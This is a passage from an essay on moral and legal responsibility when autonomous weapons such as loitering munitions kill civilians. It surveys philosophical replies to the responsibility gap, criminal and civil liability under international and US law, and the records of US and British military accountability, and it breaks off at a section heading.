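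Unlike the weapon in Sparrow's example, the loitering munition that hit the family's truck cannot want revenge or anything else. By Sparrow's own account, the officer who launches it is responsible for the strike much as an artillery officer would be. A weapon steered by a general-purpose AI agent that made its own plans would be closer to his example. His argument therefore applies mainly to weapons that armies may build, and it gives much less reason to reject the ones they already have.

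### Does the gap exist?

The philosopher Ann-Katrien Oimann sorts the replies by whether there is a gap, whether it is new, and whether anything can close it. She says those who deny the gap often think of the weapon as a tool, while those who accept it compare the weapon with a soldier. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* similarly divides the replies among sceptics, people who accept the gap without much concern, and people who worry about it.

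Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, compares robots with soldiers to deny that there is a responsibility gap. Commanders can be responsible for what their subordinates do, and a US Army regulation makes them responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". To explain how that could be fair, he defines control in terms of orders. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if she gave it and would not happen if she didn't.

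If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound, she controls whether bombs fall on it. Suppose she instead orders the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it hits a truck. She didn't control whether it hit that particular truck, because in a slightly different situation it would have hit another truck or nothing. She still controlled whether the weapon was out there with some chance of hitting something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and he thinks control over it is enough for responsibility.

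Himmelreich gives the example of a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him. Since the killer means harm and a commander may not, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die, which is the opposite of what the leader wanted. The leader still has to answer for taking the risk, but may not deserve blame.

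Three claims cannot all be true here:

- The commander does not control the particular strike.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular strike.

Himmelreich gives up the last one. He holds the commander responsible for taking a risk. If two officers launch identical weapons on equally good evidence and one weapon kills a family, both officers have the same thing to answer for. That is a reasonable view of moral luck, but the relatives want someone to answer for the deaths, not just the risk. Himmelreich also argues mainly for answerability, which means owing people reasons and perhaps an apology, and he leaves open when a commander deserves blame. His reply therefore does more to secure an explanation than to restore what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability.

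Himmelreich's argument requires the commander to foresee only that the weapon might hit an illegitimate target, which he thinks is obvious to anyone. He adds that people should have to foresee more when the stakes are higher, and that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons malfunction.

To see who could foresee what, suppose each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong target. The chance of at least one such error in *n* launches is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

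| Launches | Chance of at least one wrong target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An officer who launches one munition can reasonably expect it to hit a proper target, but a ministry that buys 5,000 and expects to use them all can be almost sure that at least one will not. Although an error rate doesn't identify the bad launch in advance, as Matthias rightly says, the ministry can tell from it how much error it is accepting. Most of the relevant foresight therefore lies with people well above the officer's rank. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the tests resembled the battlefield. If civilians start driving the same trucks as the army, the tested rate no longer applies.

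Himmelreich extends his reply to weapons that deliberately attack illegitimate targets, as in Sparrow's case. This extension is less convincing, because a commander cannot use tests of how often a weapon misidentifies trucks to estimate how likely it is to take revenge.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects as incoherent the middle ground that Sparrow describes, where a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a real agent or a social institution in physical form, a set of human decisions run on a computer. In a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he writes that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out the procedure.

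If the weapon is not an agent, the people behind it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable malfunction. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility itself, but it may also have rights, so reprogramming it or making it fight could be a serious wrong. Robillard thinks talk of a responsibility gap is dangerous because it lets designers and officers avoid asking what they did wrong.

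Child soldiers are a good counterexample to Robillard's either-or. They make decisions, yet few people would hold a nine-year-old fully responsible for them. The objection matters little for present weapons, which are clearly not agents. For those weapons, responsibility depends on what people "should have known", so Robillard needs a standard for how much testing and checking is enough. A reader who commented on his post suggested that a responsibility gap could exist in practice even if there is none in principle, because the link between many people's decisions and one death may be too weak to assess.

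In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard denies the gap in another way. The philosopher John Danaher summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If responsibility for a harm traces back to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine is not the kind of thing anyone can blame, it was a mistake to demand a responsible party and there is again no gap.

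This argument applies even when nobody could have foreseen the death. But it doesn't answer Sparrow. Even if it is a mistake to look for a culprit after a death that was nobody's fault, it can still make sense to demand, before the war, that armies use only weapons whose killings someone would have to answer for, and armies can meet that demand.

### Is it new?

Some philosophers accept that there is a gap but deny that machines created it. Patrick Taylor Smith argued in 2019 that human forces also routinely cause deaths that nobody answers for. Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems with police dogs and racehorses, which people train and use without being able to predict everything they do. A handler is to blame for a dog's bite if he was careless, but if he took every reasonable precaution, Köhler thinks the bite was an accident and no moral puzzle remains.

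*Find the Gap* (2024) makes the point more generally. People often act with incomplete knowledge and limited control, and if that were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anybody would be responsible for anything. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), argue that the debate repeats a dispute, older than learning machines, about how responsibility relates to resentment, gratitude and similar reactions. One view is that people resent wrongdoers because they are responsible, and the other is that being responsible is just being someone it is appropriate to resent. Whether a machine leaves a gap depends partly on which view one accepts.

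The comparison with existing wars can mislead, though, because it mixes deaths that go unpunished with deaths for which nobody is morally responsible. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is guilty even if no court tries him. His army has failed to hold him to account, but there is no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. A closer human parallel to that gap is a shell that kills a family after everyone involved took proper care. Unpunished war crimes can show that accountability is weaker than people assume, which bears on premise 4 of the trade-off, but they do not show that human soldiers leave the same gap in moral responsibility as Sparrow's robots.

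### Can it be closed?

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military hierarchy already provides the solution. It divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits how much each may decide alone. If an autonomous weapon were part of that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors could share responsibility for its actions.

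In the case of the family's truck, a minister may have approved the purchase, engineers trained the classifier, testers measured its errors, a staff officer set the search area and another officer launched the munition. If the testers knew that the classifier confused civilian trucks with military ones, but the officer who launched the munition didn't, the blame belongs to whoever failed to pass on the warning. Schulzke's solution works only if somebody can foresee each part of the danger and tell the others, though no single person has to foresee all of it. If nobody at any level could have foreseen the error, there is no blame to share.

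Oimann objects to solutions of this kind because designing a weapon is separate from using it. An engineer who is responsible for a poor design is not automatically responsible for the attack. But she also notes that designers of autonomous weapons make some of the decisions about targets that users used to make. Whoever writes the target profile has helped choose the victims, which makes it more reasonable to hold that person responsible for the attack as well.

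Kiener thinks that AI produces an *abundance* of responsibility rather than a gap, with many people responsible for the same harm. This is possible because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. Two men who push a third off a cliff are each fully to blame. But it is easier to show that ten people owe a victim's family an explanation than to show that any of them did something bad enough to deserve punishment.

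Matthias treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse people, but Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that it is a reason to blame them. The laws of war require commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. If nobody can reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, using it there is wrong, and those in the chain of command who authorise its use are culpable for ignoring their duty to minimise harm. In the same way, people blame a drunk driver for driving drunk, even if he was unable to control his car when he hit someone. Porter also traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task, in a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms.

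Filler also expects audit trails to improve accountability, since records of what a system proposed and rejected are evidence about the commander too. Such records would help an investigator establish what the commander knew, but they would not help assign responsibility if she had good reason to trust the weapon and it failed anyway.

Leveringhaus (2022) agrees that lack of predictability is the main problem with autonomous weapons at present, and thinks that some of the usual ethical objections apply equally to older weapons. If that is right, better testing should make autonomous weapons more acceptable. But it would also make it harder to blame anyone on the rare occasion when one kills the wrong person, because it is more reasonable to trust a more reliable weapon.

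In the remaining case, everyone was careful. The manufacturer tested the weapon honestly and disclosed its error rate, and the army used it within strict limits, but it still killed a family. Nobody is to blame here under any of the replies, unless taking a small and well-understood risk is itself blameworthy. Robillard would call it an accident, as would Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare such deaths to those caused when a properly built bridge fails in a freak storm. Sparrow's argument for a ban still works only if such deaths are typical of the weapon. If most of its wrongful killings result from poor testing, hidden defects or reckless orders, someone is to blame for most of them, and he loses his reason for a ban even though nobody is to blame for some deaths.

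Another suggestion is to hold the machine responsible. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, proposes doing so by restricting where a harmful system may operate, withdrawing permissions or rewriting its code. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he notes that people already adjust how they respond to those who cannot fully understand blame. Tigard's measures might well prevent further deaths, but they look more like repairs than punishment, and Sparrow would point out that the machine doesn't suffer from them.

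*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that responsibility is a flexible set of social practices, but argues that he does not clearly explain what justifies them. It justifies them on the ground that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. On that view, there may be a reason to demand answers from an officer who could not have foreseen a particular death, because doing so will make her and others more careful. That seems fair if it means an inquiry and an apology, but it would be hard to justify sending her to prison on the same ground.

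Matthias came to see the problem as one of power as well as philosophy. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That would help when someone is to blame and escapes the consequences, but not when everyone was careful.

### Wanting someone to punish

In 2016 Danaher described a "retribution gap". He drew on psychological research suggesting that people strongly tend to look for someone to punish when they see a serious wrong. He argued that as robots take over more tasks, they will cause more harms that make people want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it. Nobody may be responsible when Matthias's lift makes an executive miss his meeting, but hardly anyone will call for a prison sentence, whereas many people will when a weapon kills a family.

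Compensation does not close this responsibility gap. A court might make a government or manufacturer pay without finding anyone at fault. The relatives might need the money badly but still feel that nobody had been punished for the deaths.

Danaher warned that people might then pick a scapegoat. In an army, the obvious candidate is the officer who launched the weapon, because her name is on the order, even if the people who knew most about its errors worked in a ministry or a factory. This is the injustice to officers that Sparrow feared. Danaher also saw an opportunity for people who think punishment should not be about retribution. If they are right, nothing is lost when no one deserves to suffer for a death, provided that someone still explains it and prevents the next one.

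In his 2022 paper, Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs somebody, and leaving the choice to a machine may spare a person guilt that nobody should have to bear. This is easier to accept when a hospital must decide which of two patients gets its last ventilator than in war, because the hospital is trying to help both. In war, the machine spares the people who sent it to kill, and the victims' families suffer for it, though they never agreed to the arrangement.

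## Who can be punished or made to pay under existing law?

Courts can punish people or order payment without deciding whether responsibility gaps exist, and legal tests differ from moral ones. A careless engineer may be morally to blame for a death without having committed a war crime, and a state may owe compensation even when no individual has committed a crime.

Suppose the loitering munition kills a family of six in their truck. An officer launched it, and a general had ordered her unit to use weapons of this type on that road. Programmers trained the classifier, a company sold the weapon, and a state's army bought it. Austria, Costa Rica and other countries told a UN meeting in May 2025 that it is unclear whom the law could hold responsible in such cases (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Whether the officer, the general or the programmers can be held responsible depends mostly on what they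 knew.

### What counts as a guilty mind

A crime normally consists of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The obvious charge here is the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. By default, the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, under Article 30 of its founding treaty, which Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events", but not if they are only aware that it might occur.

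The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less demanding and accepted recklessness for this crime (Coco, 2026, *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*). The judges followed an ICRC commentary on a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. On that reading, someone can be guilty if they accept the possibility that civilians will die, even if they aren't certain of it, but not if they never think about it, which is only negligence.

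For the officer who launched the munition, the likely results are:

| What she knew at launch | ICC's default rule | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| It would almost certainly hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| It had often mistaken civilian trucks for military ones | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Nothing, though proper tests would have revealed the fault | Not guilty | Not guilty |
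| Nothing, and proper tests had revealed no fault | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The choice of rule matters when a commander knew about a weapon's earlier mistakes. Coco imagines a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has misidentified civilians, but is under pressure to get results and deploys it in a city anyway, where it destroys a school. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's rule, a court could convict him of attacking civilians. The ICC might well acquit him, because it has generally required a defendant to have been highly certain of the outcome.

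If nobody tested the weapon properly, someone is morally to blame, but neither rule makes carelessness a war crime. National law may still cover it. Many countries punish manslaughter or neglect of duty, and the ICC is meant to step in only where national courts can't or won't act. (The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.)

### The officer who launched it

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the best-known argument that the officer would escape punishment. It holds that an operator is directly responsible only if she deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. Since an autonomous weapon can attack civilians in ways she did not foresee, she would usually go unpunished. A court could not try the weapon instead, because a weapon has no intentions and international courts generally try only human beings.

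Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) restates the argument with two additions. The first is that if the weapon relies on an opaque AI model, the operator cannot understand how it reaches its outputs, which makes it even harder for her to predict or prevent a bad strike. The second is that the accountability gap violates victims' right to a remedy under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. For serious violations, that remedy includes investigation and prosecution as well as reparation.

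The main reply is that the law already punishes reckless deployment. Crootof (2016) accepts in *War Torts* that there is a gap but thinks it is narrower than campaigners suggest. Prosecutors could already charge someone who programmed a weapon to commit a war crime, or who recklessly used one in a city when it could not tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Crootof calls these the easy cases. The hard case is a serious violation of the laws of war in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

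This reply works where recklessness is enough for a conviction, but it is much weaker at the ICC. The legal scholar Marta Bo doubts that even a lower standard would cover most operators. According to the Asser Institute, where she is a researcher, Bo argues that autonomy changes what people know and think about during an attack, so they often don't consciously accept a risk to civilians. An officer who trusts a display that presents a target as certain may not think of the risk.

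She would find it harder to say so if the army had told her the error rate. But recklessness means going ahead despite a substantial and unjustified risk. A 1 in 5 chance of hitting the wrong truck on a road full of refugees is probably such a risk, but a 1 in 1,000 chance probably isn't if the right truck is carrying ammunition to the front.

The ministry that expects to launch 5,000 such munitions can be almost sure that at least one will hit the wrong target. A court would presumably still look at the particular attack, where the risk was 1 in 1,000. The argument that the ministry knows civilians will die "in the ordinary course of events" seems too broad, since it would apply to any army that fires enough shells.

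The officer's duties may continue after launch. Coco thinks the officer could be guilty by omission if she sees on a video feed that the munition is diving at a family, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing. A working abort button therefore makes a conviction more likely, and could also save the family, provided that she has time to press it.

### The general who approved it

A commander can be guilty of a crime that he neither committed nor ordered. This is command responsibility, which Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander when:

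- forces under his effective control committed a crime, as a result of his failure to control them properly;
- he knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that they were committing it or about to; and
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation.

"Should have known" is a broader standard than the one in the Yugoslav tribunal's statute, which was "had reason to know". The leading case on the tribunal's wording is that of Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia when they massacred Muslim civilians in 1993. The trial judges read the phrase as meaning "should have known" and sentenced him to 45 years. In 2004 the appeal judges rejected that reading, overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. *Democratic Accountability for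 Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the appeal judges ruled out negligence as a basis for liability and required that information actually available to the commander had put him on notice of crimes.

Suppose that a soldier, rather than a munition, had killed the family, and that he had threatened civilians before. If a report about the threats had been lying unread on the general's desk, the general would have had reason to know even under the Blaškić test, because the information was available to him. If there had been no report because the general had never set up a way to receive complaints, the Blaškić test would probably clear him, but a court applying Article 28 could find that he should have known.

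Malik and colleagues also quote the appeal judges' remark that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". They take it to mean that a commander isn't guilty just because he knows what an autonomous system could do. The remark comes from a different part of the judgment, about ordering crimes, where the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. Even so, a general belief that such weapons sometimes go wrong seems unlikely to meet either test.

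Article 28 fits badly when a machine does the killing, though it looks like the family's best hope of a conviction because it lets the ICC convict a commander for something close to negligence. Command responsibility punishes a failure to prevent or punish someone else's crime, and Crootof and Human Rights Watch both point out that a machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot have a guilty mind. The general may go to prison if he ignored warnings about a soldier who then murders the family, but if he ignored similar warnings about a munition's software and the munition kills them, there may be no underlying crime for him to have failed to prevent.

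Human Rights Watch sees further obstacles even if a court overlooked that one. The general may not have had enough warning, and he cannot punish the weapon. He may also be unable to stop it because it acts too fast or has lost its radio link, in which case he arguably lacks effective control of it.

Some of these obstacles seem smaller than others. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about every robot with the same programming. It surely should, and more clearly than with soldiers, because one soldier's crime is little evidence of what another will do. The commander can't punish a robot, but he can ground the others with the same programming, which is probably a better way to prevent a repeat. The first unlawful strike remains a problem, because if the commander had no reason to expect it, a court can't try the robot as it could a soldier.

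There is a partial way round this, because the officer who launched the munition is also the general's subordinate. If she acted recklessly and the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt, she has committed a crime, and the general can be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. He can't be held liable this way if everyone below him was merely careless.

### The programmers

A programmer who deliberately wrote the target profile to match civilian trucks would be an easy case. So would the cyberwarfare specialist in Coco's example, who corrupts an enemy's training data so that the enemy's weapons strike hospitals and shelters. The officers who launch those weapons don't know the data was corrupted, and the specialist is guilty much as if he had fired the weapons himself.

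Programmers can also share in a commander's crime. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. If they cooperated intentionally and their plan was virtually certain to result in a crime, all three are guilty of it.

Someone who helps another person commit a crime, which lawyers call aiding and abetting, can also be held responsible for it. The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, but it can come from far away and long before, so years of work at a desk in another country could count. Under the Yugoslav tribunal's case law, the helper only had to know he was assisting a crime. The ICC's statute also requires that he acted for the purpose of facilitating it, which would exclude nearly all programmers at arms companies. Under either rule, a person must have committed the main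 crime, so there was no crime to assist if the munition hit the family because of an honest mistake in its code.

Human Rights Watch also worries that operators and programmers would blame each other and that prosecutors could not prove whose instructions led to the deaths. Crootof is not persuaded, because courts routinely deal with such disputes. She seems right about cases with good records. The larger difficulty is that sloppy programming isn't a war crime, even when prosecutors can prove who did it.

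### The company

The ICC has no power to try companies, so a victim's family would have to sue them for damages. Human Rights Watch focuses on the United States because US courts are unusually friendly to plaintiffs and US companies are among the leaders in autonomous technology. If a suit would fail there, it would probably fail elsewhere.

US arms manufacturers are immune from claims about a weapon's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. They are also generally immune from claims arising from combat. In its 2015 report, Human Rights Watch noted that combat immunity protected the maker of the air-defence system involved when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its 2025 report still lists both immunities as obstacles. The design immunity does not cover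 standard products the army buys off the shelf, which could include cheap drones, but combat immunity could still block claims about them.

Even without these immunities, the family would have to prove that the munition was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect if it does not match its design. A court can infer such a defect when a car's brakes fail, because brakes that work as designed don't fail. But it cannot infer one from the deaths in the family, because the laws of war allow some civilian deaths, and a munition might cause them while working as its makers intended.

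A design is defective if it created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Some US courts ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others weigh the product's risks against its benefits. The company could then point to the soldiers whose lives the weapon protects, while the family would have to pay experts to describe a safer design for software that the government may treat as a state secret. In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected courts to have few similar weapons for comparison. That is less of a problem now, and a rival munition with a tenth of the error rate would be good evidence that a safer design was possible.

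The army itself is better placed to sue. Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that otherwise "you don't really have liability in war". In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch sees a danger in making manufacturers pay as well, because officers might use these weapons more freely if they thought someone else would be held responsible.

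### The state

The family would probably also fail if they sued the army in its own country's courts. The US government lets people sue it for many kinds of wrongdoing, but Human Rights Watch describes three exceptions, any of which could end the case. They cover combat, harm in a foreign country, and policy choices such as which weapons to use. British courts have been a little more open. They allowed the families of soldiers killed in Iraq to sue the Ministry of Defence, but not over high-level policy or decisions in the heat of battle. Courts in the family's own country would be little help either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, ruled that Germany was immune from suits in Italy even over wartime atrocities.

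International law is much more favourable on paper. Under the rules of state responsibility, anything a state's organs do, including its army, counts as an act of the state. Malik and colleagues warn against confusing this with the rule for armed groups outside the state. Under that rule, the ICJ once held that even financing, equipping and choosing targets for a group did not amount to enough control to make a state responsible. A state answers for its own forces whether an officer or a sensor picked the truck. Human Rights Watch concedes that responsibility would be relatively easy to assign to the state, but objects to the lack of *personal* accountability.

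Holding the state responsible would still require proof that the strike broke international law, for instance because the army had not taken feasible precautions, but not proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Careless testing could therefore make the state responsible even though it is not a war crime. The state would then owe full reparation, which can include compensation and satisfaction (such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology).

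If the army did take every feasible precaution, there is a good argument that the strike was a lawful accident and the state owes nothing. Even if the state does owe something, only the family's government could take it to the ICJ, and the other state would have to accept the court's jurisdiction. When Crootof counted in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted it in advance, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

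In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, including 66 children. Iran sued at the ICJ, where the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. According to Crootof, it never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

### Making the state pay without proof of a crime

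Crootof proposes to build on state responsibility by recognizing "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as injuring someone through careless driving, for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation rather than go to prison. A war tort would be a serious violation of the laws of war for which a state must pay. The same act could also be a war crime if someone acted with a guilty mind.

Crootof wants states to be strictly liable for autonomous weapons, meaning that a state would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. She argues that it will be nearly impossible to prove who was careless with such complicated systems, and that the state is best placed to make them safer. Domestic law often treats unusually dangerous activities this way. A state could reduce what it owes by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Crootof also suggests a special tribunal, with independent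 representatives who could bring cases for victims whose governments would not.

Strict liability would also give states a reason to use these weapons less. Suppose a state must pay 1 million dollars for each wrong strike, and its munitions hit the wrong target once in 1,000 launches. The expected cost is

0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 per launch,

or 5 million dollars for 5,000 launches. Halving the error rate would save 2.5 million, and so would halving the number of launches. If the state had to pay only when it was negligent, careful testing would reduce the bill to nothing, however many munitions it launched.

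In this example, an extra 1,000 dollars might make little difference if the munition costs 50,000. A rich state could treat the payments as a running cost, so their deterrent effect depends heavily on the amount.

Human Rights Watch had already criticised no-fault payment in 2015. It doubted that many governments would agree to it, and pointed out that such schemes usually exist for things society considers valuable, such as vaccines. It also argued that compensation is not accountability, because it brings neither moral blame nor much deterrence. It is right about blame, but its point about deterrence is less convincing in the hard case Crootof describes, where nobody could have foreseen the mistake. The threat of prison can't deter such a mistake, but having to pay compensation might still persuade a ministry to buy fewer munitions.

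Crootof is more hopeful about governments. Many already make voluntary payments to civilians they harm, and between 2001 and early 2007 the United States paid about 32 million dollars to victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq. She thinks states mainly dislike admitting moral guilt, so a separate word for wrongs without guilt might make them more willing to accept responsibility. She may be right, but states that pay voluntarily also choose whom to pay and how much, and a binding rule would take away that choice. No treaty has adopted the idea in the ten years since she proposed it.

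The proposal also leaves out lawful harm. In a second article with the same title, Crootof (2022) notes that nobody is liable when a lawful attack unintentionally kills civilians, however many die, and proposes extending the scheme to cover these deaths. The scholar Michael Reisman had suggested something similar in the 1990s. This would help the family even if the army had taken every precaution, and it would treat them the same as victims of an ordinary shell. It would also cost states far more, so they would be less likely to agree.

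Under strict liability, the family would get money without having to prove a defect or find a culprit. That could pay for medical care or a new home, and an official acknowledgement might also matter to them. But the money would come from taxpayers, and nobody who approved, built or launched the munition would necessarily suffer any consequence. The relatives might also learn less about what happened, because the state could pay them and keep its records closed. To prove negligence, they would have to demand test results and question the people who wrote the target profile.

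## Are soldiers and commanders held to account now?

The relatives of the family in the truck would probably never see anyone convicted, and they might do no better if a soldier had fired the missile. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons therefore have to show that these weapons create a larger gap in accountability than the one that exists when states use only human soldiers.

Heller's examples are errors of a kind soldiers have always made. A soldier fires a missile at an ammunition depot, and dozens of civilians arrive while it is in the air. Another attacks a Red Cross ambulance that he mistakes for an enemy tank. A third shoots a small child because he thinks the child's stuffed animal is a grenade. None of them has committed a war crime if his belief was honest, even if it was grossly negligent, and so no commander is guilty of failing to prevent one. Heller accepts that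 machines will also make errors for which no court can convict anyone, but what matters to him is whether they will make more of them than soldiers do.

Heller even thinks that having many people behind a machine could help prosecutors. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for army ones and kills a group of policemen, the officer who launched it may not have known it could make that mistake, but the programmer who tested it may have known.

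A little algebra makes his test clearer. Suppose that in the same fighting soldiers would kill *H* people wrongfully and machines would kill *M*. Someone answers for a share *a* of the soldiers' wrongful killings and a share *b* of the machines'. Machines leave fewer killings unanswered if

M(1 − b) < H(1 − a)

In the worst case for machines, nobody ever answers for what they do, so *b* is 0. Machines then have to reduce wrongful killings by more than *a*, the share for which soldiers now answer. If *a* is 90 percent, machines have to prevent more than 90 percent of wrongful killings, but if it is 5 percent, they only have to prevent more than 5 percent. Nobody has measured *a* properly, but court records and inquiries give some idea of it.

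The legal scholar Marta Bo, who doubts that courts could convict most operators of recklessness, rejects the contrast between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, her May 2025 reply to Heller in the same journal, she points out that armies mostly plan to combine people with software. Programmers and data labellers shape what the software proposes, which in turn shapes what officers decide. A person can also make what the researcher Jonathan Kwik calls a forced error, a mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable, and it is then hard to say whether the error was human or mechanical. Bo adds that armies do not publish how often soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no human error rate to compare with a machine's.

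Bo agrees that there is already a gap in accountability for soldiers, and thinks it is wider than Heller allows, but she denies that anyone has to accept it. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan have described how everyone involved in an air strike can feel innocent. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, while the commander thinks he acted on good information. Bo suspects that the word "mistake" often hides failures in how an army chooses its targets. She expects criminal law to focus more on people who fail to supervise a system, or who use it despite a risk they could have foreseen.

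Bo's first objection changes what should be compared, but an army could still compare units that use the software with units that don't. She is more persuasive about inevitability. But a law that let courts punish careless targeting would presumably apply to officers who carelessly launch autonomous weapons as well as to those who carelessly call in air strikes. Such a reform could shrink both accountability gaps without making the gap for machines the larger one.

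### Soldiers suspected of crimes

The best data on how the US military treats its own suspected war criminals comes from journalists. The New Yorker's *In the Dark* podcast team collected every case it could find in which the military had investigated possible violent war crimes by its members in Iraq or Afghanistan, or deaths in its custody there. Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) describes the results.

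| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases the military investigated | 781 |
| Cases dismissed because investigators did not believe there was a crime | at least 65% |
| Cases in which investigators found probable cause for a crime, a breach of the rules of engagement or unjustified force | 151 |
| Alleged perpetrators in those 151 cases | 572 |
| People convicted | 130 |
| Alleged perpetrators apparently sentenced to any confinement | fewer than 1 in 5 |
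| Median sentence | 8 months |

Even when the military's own investigators believed the allegations, courts convicted about 23 percent of the alleged perpetrators. Commanders dealt with most of the others and could impose extra duty, demotion or a reprimand. Commanders seem almost never to have faced consequences for what their subordinates did.

In November 2005, US marines killed 24 civilians in Haditha, Iraq, after a bomb killed one of their comrades. Prosecutors charged four marines with murder. Three of the cases collapsed, and the squad leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to one count of negligent dereliction of duty. His only punishment was a demotion, which his own lawyer compared to a parking ticket. Other soldiers have been punished severely. Those who raped a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and murdered her and her family in 2006 received sentences of up to 110 years, and a civilian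 court sentenced one of them to life in prison.

These figures could overstate or understate how often soldiers are held to account. The military often destroys the files of cases that end in acquittal or dismissal but keeps better records of convictions, so the real conviction rate could be lower than 23 percent. Unreported crimes aren't in the database. On the other hand, some of the 572 may have been innocent or only marginally involved, and a demotion is also a form of accountability, if a weak one. Many of the cases concern abuse of prisoners, so the percentage can't simply be used for *a*, the share of wrongful killings for which someone answers.

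The journalists also had trouble finding out what had happened. Since the aftermath of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, each branch of the US military has had to keep a central collection of war-crimes reports. When the journalists asked the Navy for its collection, it replied that its depository contained no records. They had to sue the military repeatedly over four years to get the information they have.

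Britain's record looks worse. In 2010 the government set up the Iraq Historic Allegations Team, which received more than 3,400 allegations of unlawful killing and ill-treatment by British soldiers. It closed in 2017 and passed its remaining cases to a smaller unit, which closed in 2021. Neither produced a prosecution. In 2020 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court concluded that there was a reasonable basis to believe British soldiers had committed war crimes against detainees, but she ended her examination because she could not show that Britain had shielded the soldiers from justice.

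Earlier British courts martial convicted a few soldiers. Corporal Donald Payne served a year for inhumane treatment of detainees, including Baha Mousa, a hotel receptionist who died in British custody in Basra with 93 injuries. The Ministry of Defence agreed to pay £2.83 million to Mousa's family and nine other men.

The British numbers need more caution than the American ones because they include every allegation, even bad ones. A large share came through Phil Shiner, a solicitor whom a tribunal struck off in 2017 for dishonesty in his handling of Iraq cases. A low prosecution rate among weak claims would be proper, but it is harder to explain why thousands of claims led to no prosecutions when an outside prosecutor found some of them credible.

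Both records mostly concern deliberate violence, such as beating detainees, where the law clearly allows prosecution, so they are poor evidence about loitering munitions. An officer who used such a weapon to murder someone might even be easier to convict than a soldier who used a rifle, because the weapon keeps logs and many of the American cases failed for lack of evidence. Most uses of autonomous weapons are better compared with attacks that soldiers believed were lawful.

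### When people choose the wrong target

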